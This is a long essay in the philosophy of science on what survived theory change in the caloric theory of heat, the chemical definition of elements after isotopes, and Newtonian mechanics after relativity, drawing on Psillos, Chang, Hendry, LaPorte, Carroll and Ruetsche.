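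The conclusion is right, but the proof needs the rival to deliver exactly as much heat to the condenser as the reversed engine removes. Clausius identified this premise in *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850), noting that Carnot expressly says no heat is lost. If Joule was right, heat does disappear when an engine does work. Suppose both engines take 1,000 joules from the boiler, and the reversible one passes 800 to the condenser while the rival passes 750. When the rival drives the other backwards, 50 joules of work are again left over, but the condenser has lost 50 joules of heat. That heat accounts for the extra work, so no energy has been created and Carnot's contradiction no longer follows.

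Rudolf Clausius kept the conclusion but based it on a different premise, that heat doesn't pass from a cold body to a hot one unless something else changes as well. Suppose the rival engine takes 800 joules from the boiler, does only 200 joules of work and passes 600 joules to the condenser. That work can drive the reversible engine backwards, so that it removes 800 joules from the condenser and delivers 1,000 to the boiler. The work cancels out, and the only lasting result is that 200 joules of heat have moved from cold to hot, which the premise rules out. MacTutor's *Rudolf Julius Emmanuel Clausius* credits the paper in which Clausius made this argument with the first statement of the basic idea of the second law of thermodynamics.

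Carnot had no formula for the limit. The modern one follows from the behaviour of an ideal gas, in which the heat taken in at the boiler and the heat given off at the condenser are in the same ratio as the two temperatures, measured from absolute zero. The largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is therefore

1 − Tc/Th

where Tc is the temperature of the condenser and Th that of the boiler. With a boiler at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 kelvin), it is about 21 per cent. Carnot would not have accepted this way of putting his result, because on his theory no share of the heat turned into work.

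### What survived, and what lost its meaning

Thermometer readings and the calculations for mixing survived the caloric theory, and the readings gained a better foundation. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagree between their fixed points, so when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw that Carnot's limit depends on temperature and not on any particular substance, and he used it to define a scale that does not depend on the choice of liquid.

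"The amount of heat in a body" did not survive. Take two kilograms of water at 20 °C, warm one to 50 °C over a flame, and stir the other until it reaches the same temperature. The first has received 126 kilojoules of heat and the second none, yet no test can tell them apart. So there is no fact about how much heat either one now contains. What they share is a gain in internal energy, and the rule for it is

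ΔU = Q + W

where ΔU is the gain in internal energy, Q is the heat that enters and W is the work done on the water. Only the sum depends on the state of the water. How it divides into heat and work depends on what somebody did to it. Clausius himself went on speaking of the heat in a body, by which he meant the energy of its moving particles, but physicists now mostly keep the word for energy on its way from a hotter body to a colder one.

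The concept of a body's quantity of heat was not insulated from the loss of caloric. Chemists could talk about the heat in a flask without naming caloric, just as a table's owner can talk about its width without naming atoms, but their inferences assumed that the amount of heat changed only when heat entered or left. Once that assumption failed, the quantity of heat in a body was undefined, and any goal of preserving it would have been too. Everyday talk about heat was less affected. People still complain that an open door lets the heat out, and they are right to close it, because treating heat as a stock works when no mechanical work is warming the room. Physicists also kept the terms "latent heat" and "heat capacity", although "capacity" suggests a container and "latent" suggests something hidden inside it. On Clausius's account, latent heat is no longer heat, because it has gone into the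 work of separating molecules and pushing back the air.

### Did the successful parts survive?

Philosophers have argued about this episode because it bears on whether a theory's success is a sign that it is true. In the 1980s, Larry Laudan listed thirteen theories that had been successful but turned out to be false, among them the caloric theory, the phlogiston theory of combustion and several theories of the ether. He argued that if today's theories are close to the truth, the older ones cannot have been, since they posited things that don't exist. Because the older theories succeeded anyway, he concluded that the success of today's theories is no reason to think they are close to the truth.

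Psillos first shortens the list by counting only theories that belong to a mature science and made predictions their makers had not built into them. This excludes the four humours of ancient medicine, but the caloric theory passes both tests. His main reply is therefore to divide a theory into parts. A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction only if the other assumptions could not yield the prediction without it and no independently motivated alternative could replace it. If later scientists kept the parts that earned the credit, success is still evidence of truth.

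A philosopher who knows which parts of a theory survived can easily credit them, in hindsight, with the theory's success. Psillos answers this objection by arguing that Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot themselves trusted the laws but treated the material fluid with suspicion. Psillos's *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) names three bodies of theory that did not need the fluid: the laws of measuring heat, the laws of gases that change volume without exchanging heat, and Carnot's theory of engines.

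Hasok Chang disputes this history in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2002), arguing that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, so the case still favours Laudan. He adds that even where scientists have kept part of a theory, this doesn't show that the part is true.

The examples do not all support the same conclusion. Psillos is most convincing on the speed of sound. Newton assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes, and his result was about 15 per cent too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it by supposing that the compressed air warms up and has no time to lose the heat. A caloric theorist would say that compression had released caloric that was combined with the air, but the correction requires only that the air gets warmer, which is observable.

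Latent heat fits Chang's argument better than Psillos's. Psillos counts the claim that heat can remain in a latent form among those that contributed to the caloric theory's success and deserved belief. Scientists still accept the measured quantities, but not the claim that the heat remains in the body, which Lavoisier explained by caloric bound into it.

Carnot's limit is the hardest case to classify. His proof did not depend on heat being a fluid, as Psillos says, but it did depend on heat being conserved, which is false. Psillos could reply that another premise was available, because he lists the principle that heat flows only from warm to cold among the settled beliefs of the period. Clausius's version of the proof starts from a stronger form of that principle and does not require heat to be conserved. This seems to me a good defence of the claim that Carnot's result *could have* rested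 on assumptions that survived, but a weaker defence of the claim that it did. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric*, an essay on Carnot's work, suggests that he may have reached many of his conclusions because he thought of heat as matter.

Some philosophers doubt that history can settle the argument, because each side describes the history in its own terms. In *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, Cañas (2025) thinks ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle it, and proposes comparing the rival accounts of what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat was material. This comparison would test Psillos's answer to the charge of hindsight, but it would not show whether a proof needed a hypothesis, because a scientist can doubt a premise and still depend on it.

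Whether caloric was abandoned depends partly on a choice of words. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what people might now be saying if physicists had kept the term, and points out that dropping a word can hide a continuity. Carnot's engine provides a possible example. If a reversible engine takes 1,000 joules from a boiler at 373 kelvin, it passes about 786 to a condenser at 293 kelvin. Dividing each quantity of heat by its temperature gives about 2.68 joules per kelvin both times. This quantity, which Clausius later named entropy, passes through the engine undiminished, as Carnot thought caloric did. Physicists could have called it caloric, but they would have had to give up the idea that caloric cannot be created, because Joule's paddle creates entropy as it turns.

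## Chemical elements after the discovery of isotopes

Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 table of simple substances listed caloric alongside oxygen and hydrogen. Chemists later dropped caloric and kept the other two. In the 1910s, they learned that atoms of what they had called one element could differ in weight, and they had to decide what an element was.

Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, finds two ideas of an element in Lavoisier's work. Officially, Lavoisier counted a substance as simple until someone broke it down. But when he explained reactions, he treated an element as a component that survives chemical change and helps to explain how its compounds behave. He thought, for example, that oxygen made acids acidic.

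Dmitri Mendeleev, who published his periodic table in 1869, distinguished an element as a pure substance, such as chlorine gas, from the element that is also present in its compounds. Chlorine gas is green and poisonous, and table salt contains chlorine but none of this gas. Mendeleev gave the places in his table to elements in the second sense. He reasoned that some property of chlorine must stay the same in the gas and the salt, and he took that property to be atomic weight, the weight of an element's atoms relative to a standard. This fit John Dalton's atomic theory, in which all atoms of an element are identical.

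### One place, several weights

Radioactivity upset this scheme. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* gives the rules that Kasimir Fajans and Frederick Soddy published in 1913. An atom that emits an alpha particle becomes an atom of the element two places to the left in the periodic table, and one that emits a beta particle moves one place to the right. An alpha particle weighs about four units and a beta particle almost nothing, so an atom that emits one alpha and two beta particles returns to its original place but is about four units lighter.

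Soddy concluded that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. He called substances that share a place isotopes, and chemical analysis could not tell them apart. One of them was radium G, the end product of radium's decay. Its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while the listed weight of ordinary lead was 207.1. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes Soddy's prediction that such end products "should be 'lead'". Soddy also reported that his colleague Alexander Russell considered radium G a different element from lead, though chemists could not separate the two. In another paper of the same year, Soddy himself wrote of "distinct elements" in one place.

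Fajans, in Karlsruhe, counted isotopes as different elements, while Fritz Paneth and George de Hevesy, in Vienna, counted them as one, a debate that Nye (2015) mentions. Fajans had a good case. Isotopes differ in weight, the property Mendeleev had used, and Dalton's theory allowed no such differences within an element. By Lavoisier's official definition, a gas that can be separated into two kinds is not simple. The obvious alternative to weight was the electric charge of the nucleus, which some chemists considered a matter for physicists.

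In 1916 Paneth argued that nuclear charge should define an element. He accepted that differences in mass give isotopes slightly different thermodynamic behaviour. But isotopes undergo the same reactions, so a chemist can substitute one for another, and he thought this was what mattered in chemistry.

The problem soon spread beyond radioactive substances. Aston (1919) reported that chlorine consists of at least two isotopes, which he found by separating charged atoms according to mass. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms have a weight near 35 and 24 per cent a weight near 37, so the average is

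0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

No chlorine atom has chlorine's measured atomic weight, which is an average over a mixture of isotopes. Mendeleev had arranged the elements by such averages, which are a strange basis for classifying atoms. Chemists who wanted to keep using weight would have had to give each isotope its own place, and in the 1930s Ida Noddack proposed a system of about 260 "isotope-elements". Hendry points out that chemists could preserve Mendeleev's table only by changing the property that determined each element's place.

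In 1923, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) proposed to define an element by its atomic number, the number of units of positive charge on the nucleus. Under this definition, any atom with 82 units is lead, whatever it weighs. The philosopher Brad Wray considers the change a scientific revolution, but Scerri (2023), in *A New Response to Wray and an Attempt to Widen the Conversation*, disagrees. Mendeleev had already put tellurium before iodine because of their chemical properties, although tellurium is heavier. Nearly every other element stayed in the same order when chemists switched to atomic number.

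### Why the weight of the nucleus hardly matters

Atoms form bonds through their outer electrons, and the charge on the nucleus determines how many electrons an atom has and how tightly it holds them. Isotopes have the same charge, so they form the same bonds. Their masses affect only how those bonds vibrate. Two bonded atoms behave roughly like weights on a spring, with a frequency of

ν = (1/2π)√(k/μ), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

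Here k is the stiffness of the bond, which is almost exactly the same for all isotopes, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the atoms. Quantum mechanics says that a bond always keeps at least an energy of ½hν, where h is Planck's constant. A bond to a lighter isotope vibrates faster, so it has more energy to begin with and needs less to break. If breaking the bond is the slow step in a reaction, the lighter isotope reacts faster by a factor of about

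exp(ΔE/RT)

where ΔE is the difference between the two starting energies per mole, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature.

Replacing chlorine-35 with chlorine-37 in a carbon–chlorine bond lowers the frequency by about 0.7 per cent, and the lighter isotope reacts only about 1 per cent faster. The effect is much larger for hydrogen because its heavy isotope, deuterium, weighs twice as much as the ordinary one. Putting deuterium in a carbon–hydrogen bond lowers the frequency by about 27 per cent. At room temperature, ΔE is then about 4.6 kilojoules per mole and RT is about 2.5, so the lighter isotope reacts roughly six times as fast.

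The discovery of isotopes had little effect on chemists' vocabulary for most elements. Which compounds chlorine forms depends on its nuclear charge, not its nuclear mass, and chemists can describe those compounds without mentioning the charge. Reaction rates also depend on mass, but for heavy elements the error from ignoring isotopes is too small to notice in most work.

### Heavy water

Harold Urey and his colleagues found deuterium in 1931, eight years after IUPAC's decision. Water made with it freezes at 3.8 °C and boils at 101.4 °C. It is about 11 per cent denser than ordinary water, and a cube of heavy ice sinks in a glass of ordinary water. An electric current passed through water splits the light molecules faster and leaves the heavy ones behind. Noddack argued from such separation that the two hydrogens are not chemically identical, which directly challenged Paneth's reason for counting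 isotopes as one element.

According to Hendry, heavy water also slows various metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, enough to kill fish. He calls the size of hydrogen's isotope effect "a monster, not a paradigm", because isotope effects shrink quickly as atoms get heavier.

Chemists kept deuterium in hydrogen's place in the periodic table, but in the laboratory they often treated it as a separate substance. Weininger (2015) describes how this made deuterium easy to absorb into existing chemistry, because chemists could apply the ordinary thermodynamics of chemical equilibrium to it, using methods that many students already learned. The difference in mass between the isotopes did affect their chemistry, so chemists succeeded by adding a name and reusing their old methods, not because their concepts were insulated from lower-level differences.

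### Two scales of atomic weight

Isotopes caused a longer-lasting problem for the numbers in chemists' tables. Early in the century, chemists had agreed to set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16 and measure the other elements against it. Aston also used oxygen as his standard when he began weighing individual atoms, and in 1919 he thought it was "perfectly 'pure'", meaning it had only one isotope. William Giauque and Herrick Johnston found two more in 1929. About one oxygen atom in 500 weighs 18, and a few weigh 17.

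Physicists had therefore set the commonest isotope at 16, whereas chemists had set the natural mixture at 16. Wichers, in *Can the scales of atomic weights and nuclidic masses be unified?*, gives the conversion that the international atomic weights commission used from 1940:

weight on the physicists' scale = 1.000275 × weight on the chemists' scale

Natural oxygen weighed 16.0044 on the physicists' scale, and an atom of oxygen-16 weighed 15.9956 on the chemists' scale. The conversion factor between the two scales was itself partly a convention, because the mixture of isotopes in oxygen varies slightly with its source, for example between air and water. Holden (2004), in *Atomic Weights and the International Committee*, reports that the committee considered four possible standards in 1932 and then accepted Aston's view that keeping two scales satisfied everyone.

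Having two atomic weight scales did not satisfy physical chemists, who combined data from both fields. They needed two values for constants such as Avogadro's number, and papers often failed to state which scale they used. By the 1950s many measurements were so accurate that confusing the scales, which differed by 275 parts per million, would introduce a significant error. Neither physicists nor chemists wanted to adopt the other's scale. Physicists would have had to define their unit by giving oxygen-16 a weight of 15.9956, and chemists would have had to revise a huge amount of published data. The chemist Kenneth Pitzer estimated that as many as a million figures were accurate to about one part in 10,000, so changing the scale without correcting them would have made them less useful.

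In 1957 Alfred Nier suggested to Josef Mattauch in Amsterdam that they base the atomic weight scale on carbon-12, with its mass set at exactly 12. Physicists already used carbon as a secondary standard, and the change would alter the chemists' figures by only 42 parts per million. The international union of physicists approved the new scale in 1960, and IUPAC followed in 1961.

The choice of unit was a convention, but the dispute also showed that chemists had been wrong to treat an element's atomic weight as a constant of nature. In 1979 the commission defined atomic weight for an element "from a specified source", and Holden notes that this definition no longer assumes that each element has one true value. Chemists had never mentioned isotopes when they spoke of "the weight of lead", but they had assumed that all lead was alike. Like the quantity of heat in a body, the concept depended on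 a false assumption, although in this case an average could replace the single value for nearly every purpose.

### Was the new definition discovered or chosen?

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people name a substance by picking out samples and meaning "that kind of thing". Scientists can later find out what defines that kind. On this view, gold was always the element with atomic number 79, even before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. Hilary Putnam made a similar case by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. He held that people on Earth who called it water would have been mistaken even in 1750, when nobody could have shown them why. If Kripke and Putnam are right, chemists discovered that radium G is lead.

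LaPorte (2009), in *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence*, examines the claim that scientists make discoveries of this sort. In his version of the story, as Hendry describes it, scientists who have never heard of isotopes visit a planet with lakes of heavy water. They see fish from Earth die in it and conclude that it isn't water. Meanwhile, chemists at home discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is water. LaPorte thinks neither group is mistaken, because the earlier use of "water" left open whether heavy water counted.

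Pointing at samples may not be enough to settle what a word refers to. Gold has only one stable isotope, gold-197, so every natural nugget is a sample of both element 79 and that isotope. Somebody who pointed at a nugget and said "that kind of thing" could have meant either. An AI told to make diamonds would face the same ambiguity over carbon isotopes if it had learned about carbon only from samples. Philosophers have a related dispute about what "mass" referred to before relativity.

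Hendry answers that Lavoisier's purposes settled the question. Lavoisier wanted element names to refer to whatever survives in compounds and explains their behaviour, and in nearly every case that is nuclear charge. His method of preparing hydrogen also collected atoms with one unit of nuclear charge, whatever their weight. It produced almost no deuterium only because his materials contained very little. Hendry concludes that "hydrogen" already referred to deuterium as well, and that heavy water is water for the same reason. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) also raises a difficulty for LaPorte's account.

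The argument works well for chlorine, because the difference in weight between its isotopes explains almost nothing about its compounds. It is weaker for hydrogen, since the extra weight of the heavier isotope explains why heavy water kills fish. The argument also relies on Lavoisier's explanatory idea of an element and ignores his official one, under which separating isotopes could count as breaking a substance down. Before 1913 chemists had no reason to choose between the two ideas, because nobody had separated isotopes.

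Schloeder thinks the historical record supports LaPorte's conclusion that the old usage left open whether radium G was lead, but he rejects LaPorte's explanation that the old words were vague. A sample can be pure lead by every chemical test and still not settle that question. If there had been a fact about whether radium G was lead, he argues, scientists should have tried to find it, but he finds no trace of a debate about what elements "really" are. Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade and then settled on the more convenient one.

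But chemists did debate the definition. The University of Hamburg's list of Paneth's publications includes a reply to Fajans on isotopic elements, written with Hevesy in 1916, and a note on the definition of "chemical element" from 1918. Scerri cites Pieter Thyssen's finding that Paneth stressed the continuity between his definition and the older one, so at least one participant thought that earlier usage counted. The debate removes Schloeder's main evidence that chemists treated the choice as a matter of convenience. It doesn't show that they were discovering what the word had always meant, because people also argue about which definition to adopt. Experiments could establish that isotopes react alike, but whether this should outweigh a difference in mass depended on what chemists wanted to use the word "element" for.

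Hendry's argument is also limited to names that people used with Lavoisier's purposes in mind. He allows that without those purposes, a name's reference may have been partly indeterminate, as LaPorte says, unless something else fixed it. The chemists who introduced "hydrogen" in the 1780s had a theory of elements, but people had already been talking about water, gold and lead for thousands of years. An ancient fishkeeper who saw his fish die in heavy water would have had a fair reason not to call it water.

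## Newtonian mechanics after relativity

Engineers kept Newton's mechanics almost unchanged even though physicists had replaced its basic quantities, whereas chemists kept their table of elements by changing what determined an element's place in it. Isaac Newton assumed that time passes at the same rate everywhere, that a rod has the same length for everyone who measures it correctly, and that a body's mass does not depend on its motion. In Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), durations and lengths depend on the motion of whoever measures them. In his general theory (1915), the rate of a clock also depends on gravity.

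The insulation explanation does not fit this case as it stands. Someone can talk about furniture without any words for atoms, but an engineer's equations use time, length and mass, the concepts that relativity changed. Engineers can still use these equations because the errors are too small to matter for most purposes.

### The size of the error

The error depends on the Lorentz factor. For an object moving at speed v, it is

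γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A moving clock runs slow by this factor, and a moving object is shorter by the same factor along its direction of travel. A body of mass m has momentum γmv, where Newton's formula gives mv. When v is much smaller than c, expanding the square root gives

γ ≈ 1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴

The 1 is Newton's answer, and the v²/2c² term is nearly all of the error. For a car at 30 metres per second, v/c is 10⁻⁷, so the error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A clock in the car would lose 18 trillionths of a second in an hour's drive. Using Newton's formula for the momentum of a 1,000 kg car gives the same error as leaving five billionths of a gram off its mass.

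The error grows with the square of the speed, but it is small for every vehicle built so far. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft, has reached about 190 kilometres per second, where the error is 2 parts in 10 million. The error reaches one per cent at about 42,000 kilometres per second.

Nearly every Newtonian calculation about a moving body is false if taken as exact, but an engineer's figure for a car's momentum, given to within one per cent, is still true. So a Newtonian claim's insulation from relativity depends on how precise the claim is. Precision was not an issue for the table's owner, who believed that wood has no gaps.

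### Clocks in orbit

Satellite navigation needs far more precision than a bridge does. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing a radio signal, which travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) move at about 3.9 kilometres per second, so time dilation slows their clocks by a fraction v²/2c², or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. As Ashby (2002) points out in *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, this effect alone would build up an error of a few hundredths of a nanosecond in less than half a second.

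The motion of GPS satellites makes their clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day against clocks on the ground. Gravity has a larger, opposite effect, because clocks run faster where its pull is weaker. According to Ohio State University's account of GPS, the satellites' clocks gain 45 microseconds a day this way, so overall they get ahead by 38 microseconds a day. Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds.

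Those 11 kilometres are the error in each measured distance after a day, although descriptions of GPS often present them as the error in the user's position. A receiver has a cheap clock, so it uses at least four satellites and solves for its clock error along with the three coordinates of its position. If all the satellites' clocks ran fast by the same amount, the receiver would treat most of this as an error in its own clock, and its position would change little. Differences between the satellites' clocks would not cancel. For example, the satellites' slightly elliptical orbits can put a clock about 20 nanoseconds ahead or behind, which causes a distance error of about 7 metres. A telephone network that took the time from the satellites would have the full 38-microsecond error.

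Engineers correct for the steady drift by setting the satellite clocks to tick slightly slow before launch, so that in orbit they run at the same rate as clocks on the ground. Users can then still speak of "the time" as if it were the same everywhere. This resembles the way Dai thinks people borrow formulas from new physics, except that the designers of GPS understood what they were doing. Relativity does not single out one correct time for the ground and the satellites, so the designers chose a time scale and corrected all the clocks to match it.

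### Effective theories

Newtonian mechanics is an effective theory, meaning it is accurate within a stated range, whatever holds outside it. *Emergence* (2025) lists thermodynamics and general relativity as other examples, and adds that people can use such a theory without first deriving it from a deeper one. Engineers relied on thermodynamics, including Carnot's limit, without an atomic description of their materials.

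*The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) gives the example of a ball rolling down a ramp. A physicist predicting its motion can ignore the ball's atoms and the expansion of the universe, unless the prediction has to be extremely precise. To build an effective theory, physicists choose which things to describe, decide which symmetries the equations must respect, and find a small number that measures the size of what they left out. In Newtonian mechanics that number is v²/c². In particle physics it is often the energy of a process divided by the energy at which physicists expect to need a new theory.

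Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone gave this idea a precise form in 1975 with their decoupling theorem. Suppose that a theory contains light particles and also particles of a much larger mass M, and that an experiment involves only energies E far below M. (Einstein's equation E = mc² lets physicists state masses as energies.) According to the theorem, the heavy particles can affect the result in two ways. They can change the measured masses and interaction strengths of the light particles, and they can add corrections that shrink as E/M does. In symbols,

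full prediction = light-particle prediction × [1 + a correction of order (E/M)ⁿ]

where n is a positive number, often 2. The light-particle prediction uses the measured constants, so it already includes the first kind of effect. A physicist who has never heard of the heavy particles will get nearly the right answer.

Beta decay is a good example. A neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described this as four particles meeting at a point, with a single constant for the strength of the interaction. In the later theory, a heavy particle called the W boson carries the interaction, and the strength depends on the energy it carries, roughly as

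g²/(M² − E²) = (g²/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + …)

where g measures how strongly the W boson interacts with other particles. Fermi's constant corresponds to g²/M². He could use a measured value for it without knowing that it was made up of two other quantities. The energy available in neutron decay is about 1.3 million electronvolts (eV), and M is about 80 billion. E/M is therefore about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the first correction is about 3 parts in 10 billion. Physicists did have to revise Fermi's theory in the 1950s, when they found that beta decay distinguishes left from right, but that had nothing to do with the mass of the W boson. At 40 billion eV, E²/M² is a quarter, and the four-particle theory is no longer reliable.

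A small correction is safe to ignore only when it is added to something much larger. The same example shows why a suppressed effect can still matter, since beta decay would not happen without the W boson. The boson's large mass makes the decay slow, so a free neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average, but no faster process competes with it.

*Effect of heavy particles in low-energy light-particle processes* finds that the theorem can fail for light particles of the Higgs type. Many particles get their mass by interacting with the Higgs field, and the heavier they are, the more strongly they interact with it. This stronger interaction can cancel the suppression that a large mass normally brings.

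### Carroll's argument about everyday life

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) uses effective theories to argue that future discoveries in fundamental physics will not change the physics of everyday life. He contrasts quantum field theories with Newton's law of gravity. Before Einstein, nobody could have known where Newton's law would fail. It might have failed when gravity was very weak, when objects moved quickly, or for antimatter. It turned out to fail when gravity is strong, which astronomers first noticed in the orbit of Mercury. A quantum field theory comes with an energy limit, called a cutoff, and should be accurate below it as long as quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (roughly, that distant events do not affect each other directly) hold.

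Carroll applies this to what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Particle accelerators have tested individual collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV, so he sets the cutoff there. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 eV, and a proton in a speeding bullet has a kinetic energy of about 0.01 eV. Even if we include nuclear reactions in the Sun and add a safety margin, everyday life involves less than 10⁹ eV per particle.

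New physics could still enter if the known particles behave differently from how the Core Theory describes them, or if there are unknown particles. Carroll argues that deviations of the first kind would be suppressed in the way the decoupling theorem describes, because the additional terms in the equations contain powers of the energy divided by the cutoff. A term with the square of that ratio would change a prediction about a carbon bond by about one part in 10²¹, if its coefficient is close to 1, as he expects.

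For unknown particles, he relies on a feature of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If a new particle can collide with an electron, then a collision between an electron and its antiparticle can create that particle. Physicists have looked for such particles indirectly by measuring how quickly the Z boson decays, since a new kind of particle would give it another way to decay. The measured rate corresponds to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, close to the three already known. This rules out unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the 10²¹ or so that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one hits an atom. Heavier particles could exist, but they would have to be too rare to matter.

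Experiments also limit how strong any undiscovered force could be. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, such a force between ordinary objects must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between two people. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

Carroll allows that the fundamental theory may have a "dramatically different" ontology. He concludes that everyday events depend on this deeper level only through the Core Theory, so replacing the deeper level would not affect them. He does not claim that physics is nearly finished or that particle physics explains economics, but he does think the Core Theory rules out astrology and life after death, because it contains nothing that could carry the influence of the planets or preserve a mind without a body. Astrologers do not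 talk about particles, but their claims still require some physical influence, so they can conflict with the Core Theory.

The Core Theory does not settle the measurement problem, so it leaves open whether the table's owner will both sell her table and keep it, in different branches of the wave function.

### Ruetsche's objection

Physicists support claims like Carroll's with a method called the renormalization group. They start with a theory that covers energies up to a very high limit. They average over the highest-energy processes and adjust the theory's constants so that its low-energy predictions stay the same. They repeat this to lower the limit step by step. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski showed, for a simple class of field theories with weak interactions, that theories with very different high-energy behaviour end up almost identical at low energies, where three constants are enough to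 describe them.

Philosophers have used such results to answer Laudan's argument that successful theories often turn out to be false. In *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, Porter Williams argues that effective theories support a more refined realism, in which people should believe what a theory implies about the scales where it works but not what it implies about the fundamental level. If low-energy claims do not depend on high-energy details, they should outlast changes in those details.

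Laura Ruetsche objects in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) that this only moves the doubt from individual theories to the space of theories being considered. The method compares theories within a given space, all of which are quantum field theories. Physicists expect field theory to break down when they need a quantum theory of gravity, and the theory that replaces it may not belong to the space. In that case, the results don't show whether it would agree with present theories at low energies. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own, which gives some reason to expect that the replacement will fall outside the space.

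Williams's view answers part of the objection because it makes no claim about the fundamental level, but it still needs some reason to think that the low-energy claims will survive. Fraser, in *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory*, concedes that the renormalization group alone cannot give that reason to someone already sceptical of scientific theories. He separates working out what a realist should believe from defending realism, and says that his proposal mainly does the first. Physicists can now work out how a change at one scale would affect another, and Newton's followers had no comparable method. Fraser adds that this ability may make today's physicists better at exploring alternatives than their predecessors were.

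Another possible reply is Steven Weinberg's argument that any theory satisfying quantum mechanics, relativity and a few other conditions will look like a quantum field theory at low energies. If so, the method would again apply to many unknown theories. But Carroll notes that the result is not rigorous, and Fraser says that a sceptic can doubt its assumptions too.

I think Ruetsche's objection is a bigger problem for Carroll than for engineers. Physicists would reject any new theory that contradicted existing measurements, so engineers' calculations for bridges would still work whether or not the new theory was a field theory. But Carroll claims that the Core Theory will also hold in everyday situations that nobody has tested, and this requires the new theory to behave like a field theory at low energies. He admits that a force could depend on how particles are arranged, and so appear in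 a human brain but not in a cantaloupe made of the same particles. He knows of no careful study of this possibility, though he sees little reason to expect such a force.

Ruetsche also questions what exactly survives. Fraser's main candidates are correlation functions, which describe how the values of a field at distant points are related. These are so closely connected to the results of collisions that believing in them may amount to believing in those results. Fraser accepts that realists need a more precise account of what else they are committed to. Until they have one, effective theories give better reasons to expect predictions to survive than to expect any particular entities to.

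More recently, Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, has questioned whether the renormalization group explains why the theories in the Standard Model belong to the small class that physicists call renormalizable. Physicists usually remove each constant's units by multiplying it by a power of the sliding energy limit, and that factor causes much of the constants' shrinking as the limit is lowered. If they used a fixed energy instead, the constants would not shrink in the same way. She also notes that Fermi's theory works well although it is not renormalizable. But the way physicists remove the units does not affect the estimate for beta decay, because E²/M² comes directly from the equation for the W boson.

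### Do upper-level sciences need physics?

In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave another reason for insulation, which does not depend on small errors. He argued that sciences such as economics and psychology have laws of their own that do not reduce to laws of physics. People can pay with coins, paper notes, cheques or strings of shells, which have no interesting physical property in common. If there is a law about monetary exchange, a physicist could restate it only by listing all the physical forms that money can take, and such a list would probably not appear in any law of physics. An economist can therefore ignore a discovery about the metal in coins, as long as people still accept them.

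Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece a geologist has tested is jadeite, the tests give her little reason to expect the same result from nephrite. Kim argued that the same is true of psychology. If pain is one physical state in humans and a completely different one in another species, what psychologists learn about human pain gives them no reason to expect the same laws in the other species. If the laws hold in both, the two physical states must have something in common that explains this, and psychology is then less independent of the lower level than Fodor thought.

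Physicists can sometimes identify the common feature. Steel balls and wooden balls obey Newton's laws equally well because, at ordinary speeds and energies, their different materials affect their motion only through a few measured quantities, such as mass. Kim could count this in his favour, since it explains the upper-level law in terms of lower-level facts. But it also supports Fodor's practical conclusion, because the explanation shows which lower-level details a scientist can ignore. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) argues that long lists of physical possibilities distract from a more important issue in physics, which is how one theory emerges from another as some quantity approaches a limit. For example, Newton's mechanics emerges from special relativity as v/c approaches zero.

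An engineer can calculate the error from using Newton's mechanics instead of relativity, but nobody has a comparable result for money or pain. Coins and cheques behave alike in a market because people accept both as payment, but economists have no formula for how much this explanation leaves out. Economics may still be as well insulated from physics as Newton's mechanics is from relativity.

### What "mass" referred to

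Newtonian and relativistic mechanics may use the same words with different meanings, even where their numbers agree. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn called the usual derivation of Newton's laws from Einstein's at low speeds "spurious". *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) quotes his reason, which is that the symbols in the derived equations still stand for Einstein's quantities, even though the equations look like Newton's laws. For example, Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy.

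Paul Feyerabend argued that in Newton's theory mass is a property of the body alone, while in Einstein's it depends on the body's motion relative to an observer. He thought physicists who accept relativity must give up the old concepts completely.

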